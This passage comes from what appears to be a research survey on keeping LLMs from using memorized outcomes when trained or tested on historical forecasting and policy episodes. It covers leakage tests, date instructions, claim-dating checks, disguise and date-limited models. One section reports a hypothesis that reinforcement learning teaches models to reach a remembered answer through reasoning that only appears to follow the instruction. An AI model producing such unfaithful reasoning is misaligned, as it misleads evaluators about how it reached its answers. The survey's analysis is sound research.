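Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a model that already knows the answer has little reason to search for evidence or reason about it. They suggest training on past events that the model recalls poorly. This would greatly enlarge the supply of episodes, but training may bring back the model's memory of exactly those outcomes. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. The questions that the model never got right made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the total gain in recall.

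*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training only on events after the model's release. Its proof that the training rewards accurate forecasts assumes that no outcomes leak. A developer who uses older episodes needs to check that assumption before relying on it.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff are not enough

The usual check compares a model's scores on events before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the evaluator concludes that it has memorized their outcomes. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for instance, treats a drop in accuracy after the cutoff as evidence that tests of unaided models overstate their forecasting ability.

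Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have read the answers. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecasts. Anyone using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that answers had leaked into those four models' training data.

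The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff. It has read about the governments in office and the disputes under way, and this knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a model averages 0.12 on decisions before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. The difference of 0.08 could come from memory of outcomes, stale background knowledge, or both. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't show how much comes from each. Without any memory of outcomes, the model's average on the earlier decisions could have been anything from 0.12, which would mean no leakage, to the maximum of 1. Adding more questions does not narrow this range.

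Equal scores on older and newer questions don't rule out leakage either. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 settled prediction-market questions. The four Claude models scored slightly worse on the older questions, which by itself suggests no leakage. But when Li and colleagues separated the questions by trading volume, heavily traded events were no harder than obscure ones in the older period and harder in the newer one. Selective memory of prominent events would produce this pattern, which the overall average had hidden. However, one of the Qwen models showed the same change even though Li and colleagues count both periods as later than its cutoff, so some of the change may come from the questions themselves.

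To measure leakage, an evaluator needs to estimate how the model would have scored without knowing the outcomes. One way is to compare scores on either side of the model's exact training cutoff date, a method economists call regression discontinuity. The evaluator orders decisions by the date their outcomes became known and looks for a sudden change in the score at the cutoff. Background knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden change points to memory of outcomes, which should stop abruptly at the cutoff. If the average Brier score worsens from 0.15 just before the cutoff to 0.20 just after it, the estimated leakage at that point is 0.05.

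In the planted-leakage experiment, this method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date in the model copy trained on the outcomes, and a jump of only 0.012 in the other copy. But the actual average gain per question was about 0.024. The planted documents mostly reported that events had not happened, so the model also learned to favour "no" in general, which hurt its later forecasts and enlarged the jump. The jump can also shrink because articles about the last events before the cutoff may be missing from the training text, and because some outcomes are practically certain before they are official.

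The other reference is a second, clean model whose training data contains none of the outcomes. Economists call comparing the two models' changes in score difference-in-differences. Suppose the adviser's average Brier score rises from 0.12 on decisions before its cutoff to 0.20 on decisions after it, while the clean model's rises from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same decisions. The clean model's increase of 0.03 estimates how much harder the later decisions were without any leakage. The adviser's increase is 0.05 larger, which is the estimated leakage, so its corrected score on the earlier decisions is 0.17.

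The clean model can be weaker than the adviser, but, leakage aside, the performance of both has to change over time in the same way. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GPT-5, which they had chosen in advance as a close match, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they substituted the much older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The higher estimate is misleading because a weak model has little recent knowledge to lose, so the stronger model's loss of it looks like leakage.

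Zhang and Stadie also compared real models' forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known. They found one clear jump, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. When they compared four leading models with models from other companies, they found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. Those comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so they may have missed smaller amounts of leakage.

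Neither method works well for a decision taken in 1962. Regression discontinuity measures leakage around the training cutoff, but the training data of an adviser with a 2025 cutoff covers the whole twentieth century. A clean model would have to be trained only on text from before October 1962. It would have no information about the world of 2026, so there would be no reason to expect its scores to change in step with a modern model's. Both methods are better suited to recent decisions, where they can show how much a model's forecasts rely on memory. For older episodes, a developer has to test the model's memory of each one.

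### Asking for the ending directly

The simplest test is to ask the model what happened without giving it the case file. Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They added the probabilities the model assigned to "up" and "down" and called the total its lookahead propensity. The closer the total is to 1, the more likely the model is to answer "up" or "down" rather than "unknown".

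On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name and the date, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". Before the model's December 2023 cutoff, about 23% of company-days had a propensity of at least 0.95. None of the 7,806 queries about 2024 had a propensity above 0.0001. Average propensity peaked in 2020, and in a parallel test on company investment it also peaked in 2008. Both years received heavy coverage, so these peaks are expected given the formula's w.

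A high propensity shows that the model is confident about the outcome, but not that it is right or that its memory affects forecasts made from documents. Gao and colleagues tested for this effect on forecasts by asking the model to judge news headlines. Its judgments predicted the next day's returns better for company-days with high propensity, and this difference disappeared after the model's training cutoff. So the model was using its memory even when it was given a headline.

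A model can score above chance on these tests without remembering the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether American economic growth had exceeded 2% in each of 100 past quarters. They also asked date-limited models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen date. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a strong quarter than to a weak one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Models that could not know the outcomes reached as much as 0.64 from associations with dates and eras alone. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, so all seven seem to remember the outcomes when compared with chance. Six of them also scored significantly higher than a family of date-limited models on the same questions, after correction for multiple comparisons.

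A second set of questions failed altogether as a test of recall. Arunkumar and colleagues asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on given dates, and one group of date-limited models scored 0.79 even though they could not have known the answers. Models may often be able to guess policy decisions from the period, since governments tend to repeat themselves. A developer without a date-limited model for comparison could easily mistake such guesses for recall.

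Arunkumar and colleagues also show why it is risky to infer from forecast accuracy that there was no leakage. They made 150 economic forecasts covering 50 quarters and tested whether models that could have known the outcomes were more accurate. The test could reliably detect only a reduction in error of about 9% to 13%, and the largest reduction they estimated was 3.4%. A set of 50 historical crises is likely also too small to reliably detect an advantage of that size.

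Other tests estimate whether a model was trained on a particular document by measuring how well the model predicts its wording. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, these scores mostly reflected the document's date and type. Searching the training text is better where the developer has published it. Arunkumar and colleagues found no Federal Reserve statement later than 2 November 2022 in the searchable training text for OLMo-2, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Counting the passages about a historical episode would give a rough idea of how much text about it the model was trained on.

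These tests can miss later evidence that appears in an adviser's reasons. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), Zhang and Stadie split a model's explanation into single claims, work out when each became knowable, and estimate how much those that became knowable only after the decision contributed to the answer. This could catch an adviser that opposes invading Cuba because of the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons. The method can only assess claims that the model writes down, so an adviser could still rely on something it remembers without mentioning it.

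### Checking one episode

A developer can combine these tests for a single episode as follows. The examples use the Cuban case, which almost any current model will fail, but the procedure is more useful for the forgotten disputes found by random sampling.

1. **Ask for the outcome without the case file.** Give the date and the question, and allow "yes", "no" and "unknown". Use several wordings and record the probabilities if the model provides them. Choose a question whose true answer was unusual. "Did either government publicly give up a demand within 30 days?" is better than "Did American forces attack Cuba?", because "no" is a safe guess about an attack on almost any date.
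2. **Find out what guessing would achieve.** Put the same question to a date-limited model whose text ends before the decision, if there is one for the period. Also ask the adviser about other dates. If it gives the same answer for all of them, it may be relying on a default.
3. **Ask about facts that emerged later.** For example, ask how many Soviet troops were in Cuba in October 1962. A model that gives historians' figure of about 42,000, rather than the much lower American estimates of the time, has later evidence, whatever it says about the outcome.
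4. **Ask for the verdict.** Name the decision-maker and the date, and ask which course historians think was best. The published tests do not cover this. A confident answer means that a recommendation to do the same thing deserves little credit.
5. **Run the case and date the reasons.** Give the model the case file, ask for its advice, and check every factual claim against what was available on the decision date.
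6. **Estimate what is at stake.** Use a forecast from the time, or one from a date-limited model, as the honest forecast. If it was 0.30, the event happened and the adviser says 0.65, then w could be as high as 0.5 and leakage could account for 0.3675 of the improvement in its Brier score. Better reasoning could also explain the gap, so treat this as a warning.
7. **Record the result and test again during training.** If the model recalls the outcome, keep the episode out of outcome-based training unless some further step can prevent the model from using what it knows. If it shows no recall, record "none detected". In *Beyond Reasoning*, training brought out 6% to 13% of the answers that had never appeared in 128 earlier attempts, so an episode that passes at the start can fail later.

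## Hiding the outcome from a model that knows it

The simplest response is to drop any episode whose outcome the model has memorized, but that would remove most of the well-documented crises of the twentieth century. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the memorized outcome from affecting the model's answer. These range from adding a one-line instruction to rewriting the episode.

### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

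One easy approach is to instruct the model to "use only information available before 16 October 1962." *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this approach on nine models, with about 470 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so all nine could have read the answers. The rest were settled after the latest cutoff, so none could have.

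Without an instruction, the models scored much better on the older questions than on the newer ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of this gap. It closed 91% in business but 33% in politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to a policy adviser's work, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage than company results.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little further difference. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Their written reasoning was logically consistent in 99.4% of cases, compared with 96.7% for the other six, and was slightly less likely to mention anything from after the cutoff. Yet their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 Brier points compared with 0.067. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that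 reinforcement learning rewards both reasoning that follows instructions and correct answers, so a model that remembers the answer learns to reach it through reasoning that appears to follow the instructions. The study did not train any models, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, the instruction would become less effective as outcome-based training continued.

As in other before-and-after comparisons, stale background knowledge could explain part of the gap. The study's human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they were reading current news both times, so their results don't rule this out. The newer questions also require longer forecasts. A model that perfectly followed the instruction to answer as of January 2023 would have to look at most 16 months ahead for the older questions and more than two years ahead for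 the newer ones. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from this difference rather than from the model's knowledge of the outcomes.

The study's comparison between two models is more informative. Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which was around the end of the year. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have read about. But DeepSeek had also read three more months of ordinary news, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that from memory of the outcomes. Each model's score worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, which suggests that memory of the outcomes helped, but this evidence comes from only two models and quarterly averages. Zhang and Stadie's comparisons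 mostly found no such jump.

For someone building a training set, this uncertainty matters less than it first appears. The instruction was to ignore everything after January 2023, so news from the autumn of 2024 is foreknowledge whether or not it contains the answer. The study provides fairly convincing evidence that the instruction fails, but less convincing evidence of how much of the failure comes from remembered outcomes.

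Instructions to ignore later events fail most often when the question does not ask about those events directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and measured how often their answers changed accordingly. They did so about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about something that had changed since the cutoff, such as who was president, but 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer only causally. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

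Such cases are common in policy advice. For example, an adviser can oppose invading Cuba because of the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons there without mentioning them.

Reasoning models did much better on these causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. This seems to contradict *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, but the tasks differ. The Olympics follow a four-year schedule, so a model can work out the expected answer and choose it from two options. A model making a forecast about a crisis has no such rule to apply, and something it remembers can shift the probability it gives without determining it.

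### Better instructions

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a model to "Use only information available before" a date works better than telling it to "Assume today is" that date, and that either instruction works better before the question than after it. Leading models still failed often. GPT-5.4 gave the true outcome for 49.6% of questions when the cutoff was one day before the event, and for 7.2% when it was 30 days before. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it for more than 40% at both distances. But Ding and colleagues count every correct answer as a leak, so some of the one-day leaks may have been good forecasts.

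*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two short steps before the answer. In Self-Recall, the model states its own cutoff in one sentence. In Question-Recall, it briefly lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The steps are meant to help the model recall permitted facts without a long chain of reasoning, which might bring up forbidden ones. The table gives success rates on causal questions like the Olympics one, under a stricter measure that requires the answer to be correct, not just changed.

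| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events, many of them wars and battles, had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The model had dated all of them correctly without a cutoff. The plain instruction made it answer "no" 72% of the time on average, and adding both recall steps raised this to 89.5%. The steps are easy enough to use in any case file, but the model still gets about a third of the causal questions wrong with them.

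### Checking the date of each claim

Dating each claim in a model's reasoning can remove leakage as well as measure it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* does this with a system called TimeSPEC:

1. The model searches for evidence with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising model looks up when each claim in the reasons became publicly known.
3. If any claim is too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks.
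4. A final step makes the forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The test used 1,942 questions whose answers the models could have read. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B. The middle column is the share of the stated reasons that came from later knowledge, weighted by their influence on the forecast.

| Set-up | Later knowledge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2% | 0.195 |
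| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-filtered search, no checking | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

Unchecked search gave the best score and the most leakage. Most of its advantage remained after checking, which suggests that much of the evidence was legitimate. But the final step uses a model that still contains knowledge of the outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks later knowledge without removing it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that forecasts can leak even when the reasoning looks clean, so the 0.161 may still partly reflect memorized outcomes.

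The checking lowers a model's score more when events were surprising. When the model ranked shares as of 1 December 2019, just before the pandemic, TimeSPEC lowered its score from 0.704 to 0.613 (random ordering would average 0.5). For Supreme Court cases, where the precedents were already available, the score hardly changed. Crises that took governments by surprise are probably more like the shares, so an adviser's apparent skill on them would likely fall.

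Secret documents create a problem that news questions don't have, because TimeSPEC dates a claim by when it was published. Kennedy saw the missile photographs six days before he told the public about them, so a checker that relied on publication dates could reject the central fact of the case file. It would also treat facts as hindsight if officials knew them at the time but declassified them decades later. For archival episodes, the checker should accept everything in the case file and date other claims by when they reached the decision-maker.

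### Training a model to recognise later knowledge

Checking every claim is slow, so Ding and colleagues trained the model to judge claims itself. They first considered ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, but an answer about Twitter that is acceptable with a 2023 cutoff may be unacceptable with a 2015 one. Imitating answers doesn't teach a model to compare the date of a claim with the cutoff.

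Their alternative is to train a model in temporal critique. A teacher model, such as GPT-5.4, receives a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. It explains which facts in the answer came after the cutoff and judges whether the answer is admissible. A smaller student model learns to produce these critiques. For short questions, they turned each original example into 12 by combining three cutoffs, two wordings and two positions for the instruction. After training, the developer asks the student the question, and it answers without writing a critique.

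With Qwen2.5-7B, leakage on short questions fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, compared with 35.5% after fine-tuning on answers. In longer encyclopedia-style texts, the share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 21.8% to 14.0%, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%. The explanations of timing mattered most. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with critiques of general factual accuracy, leakage in the longer texts rose back to about its original level, at 22.0%.

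The 0.75% leak rate looks suspiciously low. Since every correct answer counts as a leak, the trained model must almost never have named the true outcome, even one day before the event, when a well-informed person would sometimes have guessed it. The model may have learned to abstain or to avoid likely answers. That would make it useless for forecasting, so a developer should also check its forecasts on events after its training cutoff. The longer texts are closer to policy advice, and in those, one claim in seven still contained information from too late a date. Ding and colleagues tested only two fairly small models.

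### Why unlearning fits poorly

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it can no longer produce chosen information. Developers mostly want them for privacy and safety, where the information should be removed permanently. Historical training needs a fact hidden only in decisions that predate it. An adviser in October 1962 must not know that the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but an adviser in the Middle East war of October 1973 should. Removing the fact permanently would deprive the 1973 adviser of it, and keeping a separate model for every decision date would leave no single model to train across episodes.

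Listing everything to remove is also hard. Deleting the outcome of the crisis still leaves the Soviet troop numbers, historians' judgments and decades of writing on nuclear strategy that drew on the episode in the model. Reinforcement learning may also recover information that unlearning has only made harder to reach, as it recovered answers that Yang and colleagues' models had never produced in 128 attempts.

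*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) proposes a more flexible method. It fine-tunes one small model on text from before a chosen date and another on text from after it. The difference between their predictions steers a large model away from later knowledge as it writes. The large model's weights stay the same, so a new date requires only new small models. The paper reports that this removes both the exact wording and the meaning of later knowledge, with little loss of general ability. It is unclear whether the steering would still work after the large model had been trained with rewards for accurate forecasts.

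### Disguising the episode

All these methods are meant to control the model's memory of the outcome after the case file has triggered it. Disguising the case by changing its names, places and dates is supposed to avoid triggering that memory at all.

For decades, business schools have hidden well-known outcomes from students by disguising the case. In the Carter Racing case, students run a motor-racing team and decide whether to enter an important race, although the engine has failed in 7 of the last 24 (summarised in a blog post, *NASA, the Space Shuttle Challenger and Decision-making*, 2026). *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), a newer version, gives the team an hour to decide, with a sponsorship worth $1 million a year at stake. Students learn only afterwards that they have been considering the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had worried that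 cold weather would damage the rubber seals in its rockets. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard (Bazerman, 2011, *Launching Into Unethical Behavior*).

The disguise keeps the record of failures, the deadline and the pressure to go ahead, but it changes the stakes. A racing team might sensibly accept a 29% chance of losing an engine, whereas nobody should launch astronauts at those odds. A developer could therefore reuse the grade for the forecast (whether the part failed) but not the grade for the recommendation. Carter Racing itself is no use for training, because a model's training data will include pages like that blog post, which explain what it stands for, so every disguise has to be new and stay unpublished.

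#### How often models see through it

A model can recognise a case even after the names are removed. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) masked company names, people, dates and price movements in news about large American companies. They asked models to pick the company from four in the same industry. Three commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. If the models guessed at the baseline rate when they didn't recognise the company, they recognised it in about 47% to 64% of cases. An open model, Laya, was right in only 32%, so a disguise that works on one model may fail on another.

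Ordinary wording often reveals who is speaking, even after names are masked. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), software masked the names in a set of transcripts, changing 0.42% of the characters. At least one model with web search still identified the speaker in 85.3% of transcripts. Someone's role, together with a project and a time period, was often enough to identify them. Paraphrasing helped, but several models still identified about two thirds of the people.

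Masking works better on numbers than on text. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models masked data from a stock-trading test and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best model included the right share in its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the share and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time, which was close to chance. A case file for a policy decision is mostly text, so the results for news and transcripts are a better guide to how well masking would work on it.

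Historical simulations have often relied on masking without such a test. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) hid country names and altered minor facts in simulations of the two world wars, though the sequence of events alone might identify the wars. *BattleAgent* (2024) hid the countries, leaders, dates and places of historical battles and concluded that its models relied only on the information supplied. Yet the actions the models could choose included "Deploy Longbows", which narrows down the century and suggests one of the armies.

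A developer can adapt Dehkordi and colleagues' test to policy episodes:

1. Give the model the disguised case and the names of four episodes: the real one and three others of the same kind, from a similar period and with similar weapons or institutions.
2. Ask which one it is, and repeat with the order changed.
3. Find the baseline by asking the same question with only the general description, such as "a naval dispute between two states".
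4. Ask separately, without options, whether the case resembles a real event. If the adviser will be able to search the web, allow it to search here too.
5. Reject the disguise if the model does clearly better than the baseline.

Comparing advice on the named and disguised versions is less informative, because a model might advise differently about "the Soviet Union" and "Country B" without remembering anything about the particular crisis. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) points out that a name affects how a model reads a text through general associations, even for events after the model's training cutoff, and calls this the distraction effect.

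#### What disguise costs

Disguising a case also makes it harder for a model to understand. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' scores on eleven standard tests before and after replacing names with placeholders. The strongest models' scores fell the most. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points on average, while the weakest model lost 2.3. On a test of combining information from several documents, which is much like reading a case file, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no difference.

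The way names are replaced affects how well a model reasons about a disguised case. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each name had its own consistent placeholder, such as "LOC-1" for London throughout, 0.58 when every city became "CITY", and 0.52 when the names were blacked out. Hiding numbers can also cause errors. In one example, after the software hid two exchange rates, the model concluded that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A disguised case should therefore use one invented name for each person or country and keep the quantities that matter, or scale them all by the same factor.

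Even replacing names consistently can remove context that an expert would use. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of job-cut announcements with very different implications, which become identical once the firm's name and number of employees are removed. Likewise, the significance of a report that "Country B has called up its reserves" depends on whether B does so every summer or has not done so for thirty years. The case file would have to state such background, which would make the file longer and may make the episode recognisable again.

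There may be no good way to disguise a crisis like Cuba while keeping what makes the decision difficult. A model would probably recognise one nuclear power secretly placing missiles on an island just off another's coast, even with the names changed, and those details are central to the difficulty. Recasting the crisis as a dispute between companies would hide it, but would also remove nuclear deterrence, which the adviser is supposed to reason about. Disguise is more likely to work for obscure border disputes and trade conflicts, where the model's memory is weaker.

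Some researchers prefer to keep the history visible. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had models play out simulated nuclear crises, argues that a recognisable setting lets them draw on relevant knowledge, and that wholly invented states would test a different and perhaps less useful ability. This is a good argument when a simulation has no real outcome to remember, but in outcome-based training a recognisable setting can also help the model recall what happened. There is some evidence that removing names does not by itself make models erratic. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) replaced country names with colours in a wargame, and the consistency of most models' answers did not change significantly.

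The most demanding form of disguise is applied to all the text the model is trained on. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes models pre-trained from scratch on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places and events with placeholders. The models could recall almost no facts, but they used supplied evidence better than matched models trained on the original text. Given passages from a Wikipedia search, for instance, one answered 44.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for its match. The models were small, and the software missed 10% to 13% of names. A policy adviser built this way would also know nothing about Suez, or what the Soviet Union was, unless the case file explained it.

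### Changing the episode

A developer can also let the model recognise the episode but change what happens in it. Ada Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, does this with her students, who spend three weeks acting out the papal election of 1492 as cardinals and monarchs with their own goals, debts and armies. Palmer deliberately moves some of the historical figures in time, which makes the real ending impossible. Students who know what happened to Italy can't steer towards that ending, so they have to pursue their characters' interests.

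The same change would stop a model from benefiting from its memory of the outcome. Suppose a developer rewrites the case file for 16 October 1962 so that the photographs show missiles ready to fire with warheads beside them. The model still recognises Cuba, but it can't simply recall what followed.

Nobody knows what would have happened in an altered episode, so it has no outcome label and the developer can't calculate a Brier score for forecasts about it. Keeping the real outcome as the label would reward the model for ignoring the change. If the developer alters only trivial details, the real label still applies, but the model can still use its memory of the outcome. For more substantial changes, someone has to judge whether they would have affected the result, which is the kind of question historians argue about.

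Running the altered episode many times doesn't supply the missing label either. In Palmer's class, a powerful cardinal usually wins and war always follows, but the alliances differ each year. Such runs show what can happen under those rules with those players. If language models played all the parts, the results would reflect the models' assumptions, and an adviser trained on those results would learn to predict how other models behave.

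Altered cases are still useful for testing whether an adviser uses the file. The developer gives it the original and altered versions and compares the answers. McNamara's reasoning on 16 October implies that the altered photographs should change an adviser's assessment of a strike. If the advice and the probabilities stay the same, the adviser is probably repeating what it remembers about Cuba. The developer can also grade the altered case with a process score, which doesn't require a known outcome.

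## Date-limited models and recent episodes

A developer can make sure that a model has never read about a decision's outcome, rather than relying on instructions or disguises to keep the model from using it. One way is to use a date-limited model, trained only on text from before the decision. The other is to use a modern model and choose decisions that governments made after its training cutoff. But date-limited models are much less able than modern ones, and there are few recent decisions, and nobody knows their long-term results yet.

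Retraining a modern model on old books is less expensive than training one from scratch. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this approach in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. The model's prose passed as authentic when tested with a program trained to date text. But when experts were given a real passage and three imitations, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. A more serious problem for outcome-based training is that learning to write like an author of 1913 doesn't remove what the model has already learned about 1914.

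### Building a model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and scientific papers.

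Cataloguing and scanning add new text to old books. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names, web addresses and editors' credits, and discarded books that the scanning software had read badly. They also built the model's vocabulary, a list of 32,000 tokens, from the old text alone, because a list made from modern text would include pieces of modern words.

Modern people or models usually write the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, but Luo and colleagues took theirs from historical documents. A program rejected any answer containing a word or number that was not in its source passage, apart from minor variations in form and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after the period. A version of TypewriterLM trained on these pairs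 then wrote questions for many more answers, which produced 287,860 usable pairs. A modern model screened those pairs, so only the answers are strictly limited to period words.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with looser rules. Talkie was trained on books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Its first sample answers came from sources such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but Claude models then graded its answers and held practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version answered in the style of web listicles. Training an adviser carries a similar risk, because a grader who knows how an episode ended can pass that knowledge on through the scores.

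Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with five different cutoff dates, according to a project summary on daily.dev. Two other families come from finance, where researchers want to test stock predictions without hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, and *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DatedGPT.

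| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | about 1.5 billion | 70 billion | every year from 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per model | every year from 2013 to 2024 |

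*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, surveys the documented historical models and finds none with a cutoff between 1946 and 1999, a gap that covers most of the Cold War. Luo and colleagues mention a family with cutoffs up to 1963, but those models have only 110 million parameters and are built to fill in missing words, so they can't write advice. Copyright is probably one reason for the gap. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because later works are not yet in the public domain in the United States. A developer who wanted an adviser for October 1962 would probably have to license three decades of books and newspapers.

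### What still leaks in

The model talkie named Franklin Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

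TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this answer to a probable source, an American government series on mineral resources. In their data, every volume of the series had the date of the first, 1882, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Governments publish many of their records in long series like these, so some of the documents most useful to a policy adviser are also among the easiest to misdate.

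Liu had a similar problem with a Chinese model meant to stop at 1840. The source files had no publication dates, so a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After redating and cleaning the collection, Liu searched for signs of later material that the cleaning rules did not cover. Liu still found some, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic. None of the tests Liu ran on the finished model had revealed this material.

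Testing a finished model for knowledge of events after its cutoff is an especially weak way to detect later text in its training data when the model recalls little from any period. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events, and counted an answer as recall if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The better version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. If its training data had included text about one in twenty of the later events, and it recalled those at the same 6.2% rate, it would have recalled only three or four of the 1,168 later events (about 0.3%), compared with the one it actually recalled. On the same test, talkie recalled none of the later events, even though Levine and colleagues know that it was trained on text about some of them.

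He et al. have better evidence for ChronoGPT-Instruct, because its models recall more from before their cutoff dates. The researchers asked the models to complete a list of presidents and sentences about major events. The models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right from before their cutoffs, and none correctly named a later president or event. The tests covered only six elections and six events, however, so a developer should still test the models on the particular episode.

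### The cost in ability

Luo and colleagues compared several models on multiple-choice tests of school science and of everyday situations, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation. A model that guessed would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Text ends | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
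| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

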